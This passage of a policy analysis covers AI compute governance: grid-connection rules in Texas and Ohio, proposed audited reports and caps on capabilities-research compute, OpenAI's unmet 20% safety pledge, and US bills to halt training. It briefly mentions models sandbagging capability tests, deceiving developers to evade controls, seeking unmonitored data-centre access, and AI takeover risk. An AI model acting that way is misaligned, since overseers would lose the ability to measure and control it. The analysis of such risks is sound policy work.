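- make a financial commitment, for example by posting security for each megawatt or paying for major equipment in advance.

The invented cluster would be covered. By the calculation Tom's Hardware made for H200s, 100,000 chips need about 125 megawatts.

Texas goes further than INCITE by requiring companies to disclose similar requests. INCITE discourages researchers from submitting the same proposal to several programmes at once but does not track whether they do. Texas also has to protect the information companies disclose, because competitors and landowners would learn from a list of alternative sites where a company hopes to build. The law lets the utility pass the information to the commission and to ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, but not sell it or share it more widely.

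Requests in Texas kept growing after the law passed. By late 2025, ERCOT's queue of large customers exceeded 200 gigawatts, more than twice the highest demand its grid had ever met. The commission was still writing the detailed standards then, so this growth is not a fair test of the law.

### Minimum payments in Ohio

In March 2023 the utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in central Ohio because its transmission lines could not carry the power they needed. In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved a tariff for new data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. They must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including up to four years of building up to full demand. They must also prove that they can afford this, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

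If the developer of the hypothetical cluster trained one model for 90 days and then left the chips idle, it would keep paying for years for 85% of the cluster's full demand of 125 megawatts, or about 106 megawatts. The arrangement resembles the take-or-pay contracts that AI developers sign with cloud companies, but it is meant to protect households and other businesses.

After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio reported that requests from data centres had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Much of the 17-gigawatt difference was probably speculative, but a company with a real project might also have withdrawn because it could not finance a 12-year commitment, or moved to a utility with easier terms. The fall shows how much of the requested capacity customers were unwilling to pay for on these conditions, which the utility needed to know before it built anything.

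In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the transmission grid. The rules would include study deposits, proof of readiness and penalties for withdrawal. Wright asked for final action by 30 April 2026. FERC had not issued such a rule by the end of 2025, and the extent of its authority was disputed because states have traditionally regulated the connection of retail customers.

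### Applying these methods to AI reservations

The Texas disclosure rule would be the easiest to apply to AI developers. If a developer negotiates with three cloud companies for the same 100,000 chips, a supervising body could count three clusters, especially if the providers also report. A single question about overlapping requests would prevent much of this double counting, even if developers only had to give notice and did not need approval. The equivalent of proof of site control could be a signed contract for chips or power, which would help show that a developer's plan is firm rather than speculative.

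A supervising body with few staff could also use tiers like EuroHPC's, clearing small reservations within days and keeping its experts for the few large enough to train a leading model. However, size is only a rough guide to danger, and a developer could split a large reservation to stay in the fast tier unless the body added related requests together.

Scaling tests are harder to use. Erben and colleagues estimate that AI developers run them only a few weeks before training, so a supervising body would have to ask for the results before the training run rather than before the contract. INCITE treats a curve showing that performance keeps improving with more nodes as a reason to grant the hours, but a safety regulator might treat a curve showing that a model's abilities keep improving with more compute as a reason for closer scrutiny.

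Cutting requests, as the committees do, would also affect AI developers differently. A climate project that gets half the hours it requested can often simulate fewer scenarios and still publish those results, while a developer that gets half the compute for a training run will probably train a weaker model. A supervising body may want that, but it would have to judge how capable a model should be, which INCITE's reviewers never have to do.

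INCITE also does not need an absolute standard, because its machines have a fixed number of hours. It ranks the proposals and awards hours until none are left. A body that supervises private developers has no fixed pool of hours to divide. Refusing one company does not by itself give the chips to a more deserving one, so the body has to decide whether each run is acceptable, not just how it ranks against others.

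Deposits and minimum payments do not show whether a planned model would be dangerous. Suppose two developers each ask AEP Ohio for 125 megawatts, one to train a weather model and the other to train a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. They owe the same minimum payment, and both can show that they are serious. The second may be more willing to pay if it expects larger profits. To tell the two apart, a supervising body needs evidence about the model and the developer's precautions, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the work is acceptably safe.

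A deposit would add little even as a test of whether an applicant is serious, because the largest AI developers have already committed far more money to their suppliers. It could also exclude a careful developer with little cash, or give an applicant another loss to complain about if the supervising body refuses the run. If the body still wanted deposits to discourage duplicate filings, it could return them whenever it refused a run on safety grounds.

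## The proposal for audited reports on how AI companies divide their computing capacity

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that AI companies keep a full account of how they divide their chips among training, research and customers, and let an outside auditor check it. Outsiders have no such record, whereas DOE's computing centres can see how much time each INCITE project has used.

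*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presented these reports as a first step towards pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a procedure. The reports would be a form of notification. Dean and Larsen also want a rule that limits the share of compute for capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more capable. Their plan doesn't require approval for individual reservations or training runs.

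### From the log to the audit

The procedure has six steps:

1. **Log every workload.** The company records the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time of each job. For research it adds the job's owner, code and datasets, and links to any AI agents that started the job or that the job started. For customers it adds the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into later training.
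2. **Convert chip-hours to one unit**, such as H100-equivalents, which express different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s.
3. **Separate capabilities research from other uses.** AI classifiers and human reviewers share this work.
4. **Estimate idle capacity.** This includes spare chips, downtime and new racks that the company has not yet started to use.
5. **Publish the division**, perhaps every two weeks.
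6. **Have an outside auditor verify it.**

The conversion can change the result considerably. Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips, each worth two H100s, and uses all the newer chips for capabilities research. That research gets a quarter of the chips but 40% of the compute (40,000 of 100,000 H100-equivalents). A newer chip may also be worth two H100s for training but three for serving customers, so a single ratio cannot be right for both. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios, which would let outsiders at least repeat the calculation.

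Chip-hours also do not measure utilisation. A chip running at 60% of its peak speed does three times as much arithmetic in an hour as one running at 20%, but both count as one chip-hour. A company under a cap would therefore have a stronger reason to make its research code efficient.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the published report with the example shares below, which are not data from any company. The last column applies the first set of shares to the invented cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips, which supplies 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks.

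| Use | Example without pacing | Example with pacing | Invented cluster without pacing, chip-hours per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | 21.5 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 6.4 million |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 2.4 million |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% | 11% | 1.3 million |
| Other research | 4% | 11% | 1.3 million |

The shares add up to 98% and 99%. The rest is probably customer work that the company later trains on, because Dean and Larsen put the total for capabilities at 66% without pacing and 20% with it.

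By Tom's Hardware's figures, at least 66% of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, the same share as in Dean and Larsen's example. This figure measures dollars instead of chip-hours and includes internal work that Dean and Larsen would not count as capabilities research, but it suggests that the example is realistic.

### What the company would publish

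Besides the shares, each report would explain how the company and auditor reached them, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as something other than capabilities research. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to be sampled.

This sample would be good at finding large mistakes. Suppose one project takes a tenth of the compute in the sampled category and actually belongs under capabilities research. If the 30 draws are independent, the chance that the project appears is:

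1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

A project that takes 1% of computing capacity has a 26% chance of appearing in any one report, but an 84% chance of appearing at least once in the six full reports that fit into the 90 days of the invented reservation. Even if the project appears, its description has to be good enough for a reader to notice the mistake.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports where a false statement has consequences. They would start with the safety framework that large developers must publish under California's SB 53, and move as soon as possible to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. A chief executive who is liable for the figures has a reason to check them internally before publication. They accept that executives could still lie, that staff could deceive their managers, and that a company could drift unintentionally towards uses of computing capacity that the categories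 miss.

The reports would cover past use, so a supervising body would learn little from them about new reservations. If the hypothetical developer signed its contract 12 to 18 months ahead, the chips would first appear in the reports when it installed them, probably as idle capacity. A sudden rise in the idle share might therefore be the only warning of a large training run, and it would come days or weeks before the run. BIS, by contrast, would have had notice of the hypothetical cluster in April.

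### The auditor's two tasks

According to Lifland, an auditor has to verify both that the compute it can see is divided as the company claims and that the company is not using other compute that the auditor cannot see. A perfect log of 90% of a company's chips would be of little use if the remaining 10% were training the next model.

Records of reservations would help auditors detect hidden compute. If a cloud provider's bills show the invented cluster's full 216 million chip-hours but the developer's log contains only 200 million, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other 16 million. Auditors can compare the log with purchase records and leases in a similar way.

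However, no seller can confirm what the chips were used for. Only the developer's code, data and internal messages show this, so the auditor would need extensive access inside the company. Some customers also have agreements under which the company keeps none of their prompts or answers. For these customers, Dean and Larsen propose logging the number of tokens but no transcripts, which would give the auditor less evidence that the work was for customers.

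Lifland thinks rules that aren't about compute shares also need this kind of audit. If a regulator required approval before training runs, a company could get approval for runs on the chips it had declared and train without approval on others. If a regulator banned the internal use of new models for some months, an auditor would have to distinguish internal from external work. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential, because a regulator could enforce a rule using the auditor's findings alone.

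### Floors in August and a cap in November

AI Futures Project had suggested allocation rules before it worked out the reports. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposed that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The safety minimum would start much lower, at perhaps 5%, and rise only if the research proved useful without advancing capabilities too much. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

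The November proposal instead caps capabilities research. In the version on the group's blog, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They mean a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

They call the estimate rough. It assumes that the cap starts in January 2027 and stays at 15%, and any such estimate also has to assume that companies comply and that progress depends heavily on research compute. The August proposal gave more detail about its modelling, though for the floors rather than the cap:

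- The floors take effect when AI can fully automate software engineering.
- Companies spend the remaining 5% of their compute on capabilities research, including training, experiments and running AI researchers.
- Safety research spills over into capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the effective share is 10%.
- Without the floors, progress follows the median expectations of either of two members of the group.

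A much simpler calculation also gives about a year for the cap. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier. If a company's capacity grows at this rate and a cap cuts capabilities research from 66% to 15%, a factor of 4.4, research regains its old amount of compute after:

ln(4.4) ÷ ln(3.8) ≈ 1.1 years, or about 13 months

The company would stay about 13 months behind the research compute it would otherwise have had. If its capacity only doubled each year, the delay would be about 2.1 years. Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity because prices change. The calculation also ignores software improvements that need little compute, so the real delay would be shorter if researchers could make much of their progress with small experiments.

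Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough to prevent AI systems from taking control from people. They would use it to set up a more durable regime, such as an international agreement. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

Lifland gives a reason for limiting research as well as training runs. If a regulator delays only the runs, researchers keep finding better methods and the unused improvements pile up. Progress could then come in a burst when the regulator allows the next run, and competitors could steal the methods in the meantime.

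### The invented reservation under each rule

The table shows how much training each rule would allow if the developer had only the 100,000 chips. It assumes 40% utilisation and that the whole capabilities share goes to a single training run, so the real totals would be lower.

| Rule | Chips for capabilities research | Training compute in 90 days | Passes 10²⁵ after | Passes 10²⁶ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
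| None, with the example's 64% | 64,000 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 5 days | 45 days |
| 15% cap | 15,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 19 days | Not within the 90 days |
| August floors, leaving 5% | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 58 days | Not within the 90 days |

All three runs would still require a notice in the EU, but only the one without a rule would exceed the threshold for training runs in the abandoned US plan.

A larger developer with 667,000 H100-equivalents, however, could put all 100,000 chips on one training run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stay within the 15% cap, provided it did no other capabilities research. A percentage cap therefore restricts the size of a small developer's largest model much more than a large developer's. The cap also lets a company expand its capabilities research whenever it adds chips to serve customers. A supervising body worried about a particular training run would need some other power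 to address it.

The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would rather slow progress later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems could help more with safety research. It thinks a well-run system of risk assessments based on safety cases would be better, but it argues for compute shares because assessors would be under pressure to accept a company's claims, and a hostile government could use a subjective standard to punish a company it disliked. A uniform percentage gives the government less room to do so.

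### Separating safety research from capabilities research

Many experiments serve both purposes. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and more useful to customers. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture. The company also understands its own experiments better than a regulator does.

The August proposal would require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. Auditors would mostly check whether a company had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and then share the results with its competitors. Auditors could approve exceptions to publication, for example for code that reveals a model's design.

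Requiring companies to publish safety research can hinder that research. Safety researchers ideally test methods on the company's newest models with its real code, which the company will not want to publish. If the rule is strict, they may work on older or simpler systems and learn less. If auditors grant many exceptions, they must again judge which experiments advance capabilities. The group is unsure about the right balance and sees a competitive alternative, in which auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company could gain from any capabilities insights.

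Dean and Larsen instead count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute assigned to another category. A broad definition is harder to exploit, but safety research that also improves capabilities would then have to compete with work on the next model for the same 15%.

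Whether a company counts monitoring as capabilities research or safety can substantially change the shares it reports. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that monitors its riskiest work and adds about 20% to the compute that work requires, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Suppose such a system covered all the capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example, and the 64% included the compute it used. The research would take 53.3% and the monitoring 10.7%. By moving the monitoring to a safety category, the company could report a fall of more than ten percentage points in capabilities research without slowing that research.

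But if monitoring counts towards the cap, a company has to give up some research to monitor more. Casper and colleagues recommend that accounting standards avoid discouraging responsible precautions. Reporting the monitoring of research on a separate line, outside the cap, would meet that concern and make the reclassification obvious to readers.

### Idle chips and other companies' models

Some idle capacity is normal, because chips fail often and operators keep spares. The example's 7% idle share would be 7,000 chips on the invented cluster. If they all worked on one training run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold. An auditor therefore needs evidence, such as power readings or machine logs, that chips reported as idle are in fact idle.

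A cap also needs a rule on whether idle chips count in the total. The hypothetical developer may use 15,000 chips for capabilities research if they count, and 13,950 if they don't. The difference is small here but would be much larger for a company with a new data centre it had not yet switched on.

Work done through other companies is harder for an auditor to find. A developer can pay for access to a competitor's models and use the answers in its own research. The competitor would correctly report that computing as serving customers, and the developer's log would contain almost no chip-hours for it. Both reports could be accurate even though the industry's reported total for capabilities research was too low.

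Under the August proposal, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their own customers' data. Dean and Larsen would have each company state in its reports that it does neither. A company would be liable for a false statement, but an auditor at one company cannot see what another company's customers do with the answers they get from its AI. Auditors at several companies would probably have to compare records of large accounts, which would raise confidentiality problems.

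The reports would need a similar agreement on who counts rented chips. Each company would log the compute it uses, so the xAI chips that run Claude would belong in Anthropic's report. If xAI also counted them as serving a customer, it would appear to devote more of its capacity to the public than it did.

### An error of 6%

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong motive to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant pressure. The 6% figure is a projection for a proposed system, not the result of an audit at a working AI company.

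If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, it matters more when the reported share is small. For a company that reports 64% for capabilities research, the true figure might be 70%, a small difference. For one that reports 15%, the true figure might be 21%, which is 40% above the cap. Under the August floors, a company that reported 5% might really be using 11%, more than twice its allowance. On the invented cluster, 6% is 6,000 chips, enough to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 48 days.

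If the 6% error is relative to the reported figure, a company that reported 15% could have a true share of at most 15.9%, which would be tolerable. If it means 6 percentage points, a regulator would have to cap the reported share at 9% to be confident that the true share was below 15%. Companies that reported honestly would then lose two-fifths of their permitted research because others might be under-reporting.

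### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

The best-known commitment of this kind, made by OpenAI, had no auditor. In *Introducing Superalignment*, dated 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It dedicated 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort, to be used over four years, and expected many teams to contribute.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount. The team got a much smaller share through the company's normal budget. Managers reassessed that share every quarter and routinely refused requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about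 25 people, less than a year into the four years. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table shows three possible ways to calculate it for a company with 100,000 chips at the time of the pledge.

| Reading | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year | Total chip-years |
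|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

The most generous reading gives four times as much compute as the others. Under the last reading, even a careful auditor could not have found a breach in May 2024, because most of the compute was not due until the fourth year.

The total against which a share is measured is just as important. If the company in the table grew to a million chips, 20,000 of them would be 2% of its capacity. In April 2026 Tech Brew cited a report in The New Yorker that the team had received around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. A small share of a fast-growing total could in principle have met the pledge, but Kahn's sources measured against the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and still found a large shortfall.

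In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. Altman presented this as the same promise, but the new wording no longer refers to the compute secured by July 2023, which could make the commitment larger. However, "safety efforts" could include routine testing and product filters that OpenAI would need anyway, so the company could meet the commitment without restoring any long-term research.

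Regular audited reports would have exposed the shortfall within weeks if OpenAI had first defined the total capacity its pledged share was based on, the yearly schedule, and which work counted toward the pledge. Without those terms, an auditor could have confirmed how many chips the team used but not whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

Managers at other companies also change how they divide computing capacity internally. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, Shazeer told one of his teams less than two years later that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. If a researcher that prominent can lose an allocation, a safety team cannot count on keeping one unless the company has made a commitment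 that outsiders can check.

### Company statements in 2026

Companies continued to describe their compute in terms that outsiders could not test. Responding to criticism that OpenAI had neglected long-term, foundational research in favour of ChatGPT, chief research officer Mark Chen said that such research took most of the company's compute and investment, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). "Foundational research" could include training the next model, so an auditor using Dean and Larsen's categories would have to ask OpenAI what the term covered before confirming the claim.

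In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest run on hold while it added safeguards. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute", but he gave no figure in the remarks quoted on the blog thezvi. The 20% monitoring overhead is more informative, though a reader would also need to know how much of OpenAI's work the system covers.

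Anthropic went further in November. It postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and the company was transferring more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale internal research continued, and Dario Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some, but not all, of the delay. This is the build-up of unused research progress that Lifland warned about.

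These accounts give more detail about people and dates than about chips. On the invented cluster, a six-week delay would free about 101 million chip-hours. The developer could use them for customers, safety research or experiments for the postponed model, and an observer who knew only the new start date could not tell which. Three fortnightly reports would cover the whole period and show how the developer used the hours.

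### Voluntary and mandatory disclosure

The Institute for Progress, a US technology policy think tank, also wants to be able to move resources away from the riskiest research. It would do so only if automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk. The AI Futures Project wants companies to begin pacing as soon as possible.

The two groups also differ on what the law should require companies to reveal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues gave the institute's view that companies should publish information about the science of AI progress and how far they have automated their own research, but advised against making this a legal duty. They said mandates for public disclosure should focus on risk management, including serious incidents, along with whistleblower protection and publication of the principles that a company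 trains its models to follow.

They are cautious mainly because they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing exceed its drawbacks, and because they want to avoid creating a regulatory system that a government could misuse or that would concentrate power in a few companies. They are less worried about trade secrets. They argue that leading companies in the United States and China already know most of the general technical trends, and that the public interest in automated research outweighs a company's interest in secrecy, though they would withhold some breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

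They wrote three months before Dean and Larsen published their procedure, so this is not a direct reply to it. Both proposals would begin with companies that volunteer. Larsen and Dean hope that a company able to prove its restraint would encourage others to follow, and that a tested procedure would make later regulation quicker to write. The two proposals differ on the next stage, when Larsen and Dean would attach real liability to the figures. OpenAI's pledge supports them on this point. Voluntary publication may work well for scientific findings, which other researchers can often test, but nobody outside a company can reproduce its internal budget.

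*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* discusses agreements between rival states and predicts that checking only broad totals, such as the split between training and serving customers, will not be enough. Dean and Larsen's auditor would also examine individual workloads, which answers part of this objection, but readers of the public report would still see mostly totals and would have to trust the auditor.

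Another common objection is that China would overtake the United States if American companies limited their research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It concludes that compute limits would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Chinese companies would have less to copy and are short of chips. Each further step in capability also requires multiplying the compute used, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than that share suggests. This makes a cap less risky for the American lead, but also less effective at slowing AI progress.

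## US proposals to let the government block training

A cap on research compute would still let a large enough developer put 100,000 chips on a single training run. Several US proposals from 2026, none of which is law, would let the government stop the run itself. Few of them would require approval in the strict sense, where the developer has to wait for consent. Most would let the developer go ahead until an official or a judge intervenes, so the government would have to notice the danger in time.

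### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants companies to slow down enough to manage the risks. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, summarizes the principles in some detail.

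A developer would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the government found the risk unacceptable, it could use an administrative process defined in law to block the model's training, internal use or release.

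Under another principle, an agency would decide which safety and security measures a developer needs at each level of capability. It would block the training of a model too capable for the measures in place, even if the model posed no imminent risk. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on compute.

The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which the agency could lengthen, before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. This rule restricts how a developer uses a finished model and requires no decision about the training run. If the invented developer finished training on 30 November, it could start using the model for this purpose on 29 January at the earliest, or on 28 February with a 90-day wait. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day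 wait voluntarily. The AI Futures Project had suggested nine months in August.

### Anthropic's draft bill

By September Anthropic had given congressional offices a draft bill much narrower than Amodei's later plan. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Outside evaluators registered with the department would have to report any such danger within 72 hours.

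In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the court could also halt a company's internal use of a model. Neither account mentions a power to halt a training run, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, so it might leave the government with less power over training than it has now. Cimino said the draft does not replace export controls or other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with such a broad bar unless the text exempts them.

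Cimino also said that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include in the draft, and that Anthropic was still working out whether they could be written as legislation.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to BillTrack50, it would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

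*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an automated summary, gives the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures are nearly the same as those in Anthropic's draft. The bill differs mainly in that the secretary issues the order instead of asking a judge for it, and in that the order can apply to development.

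The government would receive far more information than it could act on. A new under secretary would receive registrations and incident reports, and would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers' safety practices. Reportable incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four triggers for a report require no harm.

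Supporters of the bill disagree about this gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill because Commerce would intervene only when catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, wants the government to be able to step in earlier and make companies close gaps in their safeguards. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

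### Emergency orders and prior approval

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, set out a fuller emergency procedure in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*:

1. A senior official whose office the law names orders a developer to halt development, internal use or release. The order takes effect at once.
2. The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
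3. If the government asks, the order stays in force while the court considers the case quickly. It lapses if the court has not ruled within a fixed period.
4. The court upholds the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the losing side can appeal.

The group expects the government to need this power rarely, because each developer's published safety framework would already state when the developer must stop. A dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate would halt development or deployment until it was resolved. Such a dispute is a much lower bar than imminent severe harm, so this rule could stop more training runs than the emergency power.

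Haydn Belfield, who works on AI governance, has proposed pre-approval, which would require developers to get permission before starting frontier training. If the agency is slow or short of staff, a training run has to wait under pre-approval but continues under an emergency power.

| Proposal | Who can stop the developer | What they must show | Speed and review | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
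| Amodei's plan | A federal agency | Unacceptable risk, or too much capability for the safeguards in place | A defined administrative process | Training, internal use and release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or severe injuries, from one of three causes | The judge rules before anything stops | Internal use and release |
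| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | A present or impending catastrophic risk | By emergency order, which a developer could ordinarily challenge in court | Development and deployment |
| ARI's framework | Named senior officials | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | At once, but for 72 hours unless the government goes to court | Development, internal use and release |

None of these proposals would require a developer to get government consent before reserving computing capacity. ARI's framework covers a company once it has begun training a model of at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. If the invented developer were a newcomer, it could sign a contract for 100,000 chips and install them without having any obligations under the framework until training began on 1 September.

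Some politicians want to ban the most dangerous models instead of judging each one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Someone would still have to predict before a large training run whether the model would fit that definition. According to thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an injunction against creating models capable of improving themselves until the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Even without a new law, a court could therefore decide whether OpenAI may train such models.

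### The June 2026 restrictions

The government restricted finished models in June 2026 without using any of these procedures. Anthropic halted access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June because of restrictions under US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June.

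President Trump had recently signed an executive order on frontier models that established voluntary federal reviews, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Amodei argued on 10 June that the order should make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By these accounts, the order did not create a mandatory licence, but in practice developers needed the government's consent under a different legal power.

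ARI complained that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The June episode shows that the government can act quickly on such criteria, but it is a poor model for approving training runs because developers cannot prepare evidence for a test they have not seen. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the models became safer between 12 and 30 June or officials changed their minds. thezvi argued that the first use of this power permanently damaged US relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability, and wanted a formal mechanism that companies could quickly challenge in court.

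### What a developer or the government would have to prove

A compute threshold is the easiest standard to apply. The hypothetical training run would use 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so its model would count as a frontier model under both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's framework. The FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning, which makes it harder for developers to stay below the threshold by shifting compute from initial training to fine-tuning. But these proposals use compute mainly to decide who is covered. As training methods become more efficient, developers can build equally capable models with less compute. ARI would have the regulator adjust its threshold regularly, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

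A capability threshold is closer to what a regulator worries about. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* gives the example of AI that triples a company's pace of software progress. Under that threshold, a company that saw warning signs of such AI would pause development unless it had protective measures in place. Companies might make their models underperform on capability tests to avoid a limit. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training the model further on the tested tasks to see what it can do.

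Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government has to prove that a training run is dangerous, so missing evidence counts in the developer's favour. A safety case reverses this burden by requiring the developer to argue that the run is acceptably safe. When nobody knows how capable the next model will be, who bears the burden of proof may determine the outcome in more cases than the exact wording of the standard.

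A good safety case would cover failures as well as expected results. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might need plans for a run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model that tries to gain unmonitored access to the company's data centre. Assessors would also need to be confident that managers would follow those plans. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubted that a regulator could specify a risk report that a determined company could not easily game, and noted that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another of its own.

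### A limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project also worked through a numerical limit, as an illustration. Suppose that AI progress at full speed takes 18 months to get from systems that fully automate coding to systems that outperform top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. Regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, each could then incur a risk of roughly 1% a month. The figures fit together if the risks are independent and the period stays at 18 months:

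1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

But the regulation is supposed to lengthen the period, and over 30 months the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. A regulator would therefore have to lower the monthly limit as it slowed companies down, or limit the total risk over the whole period.

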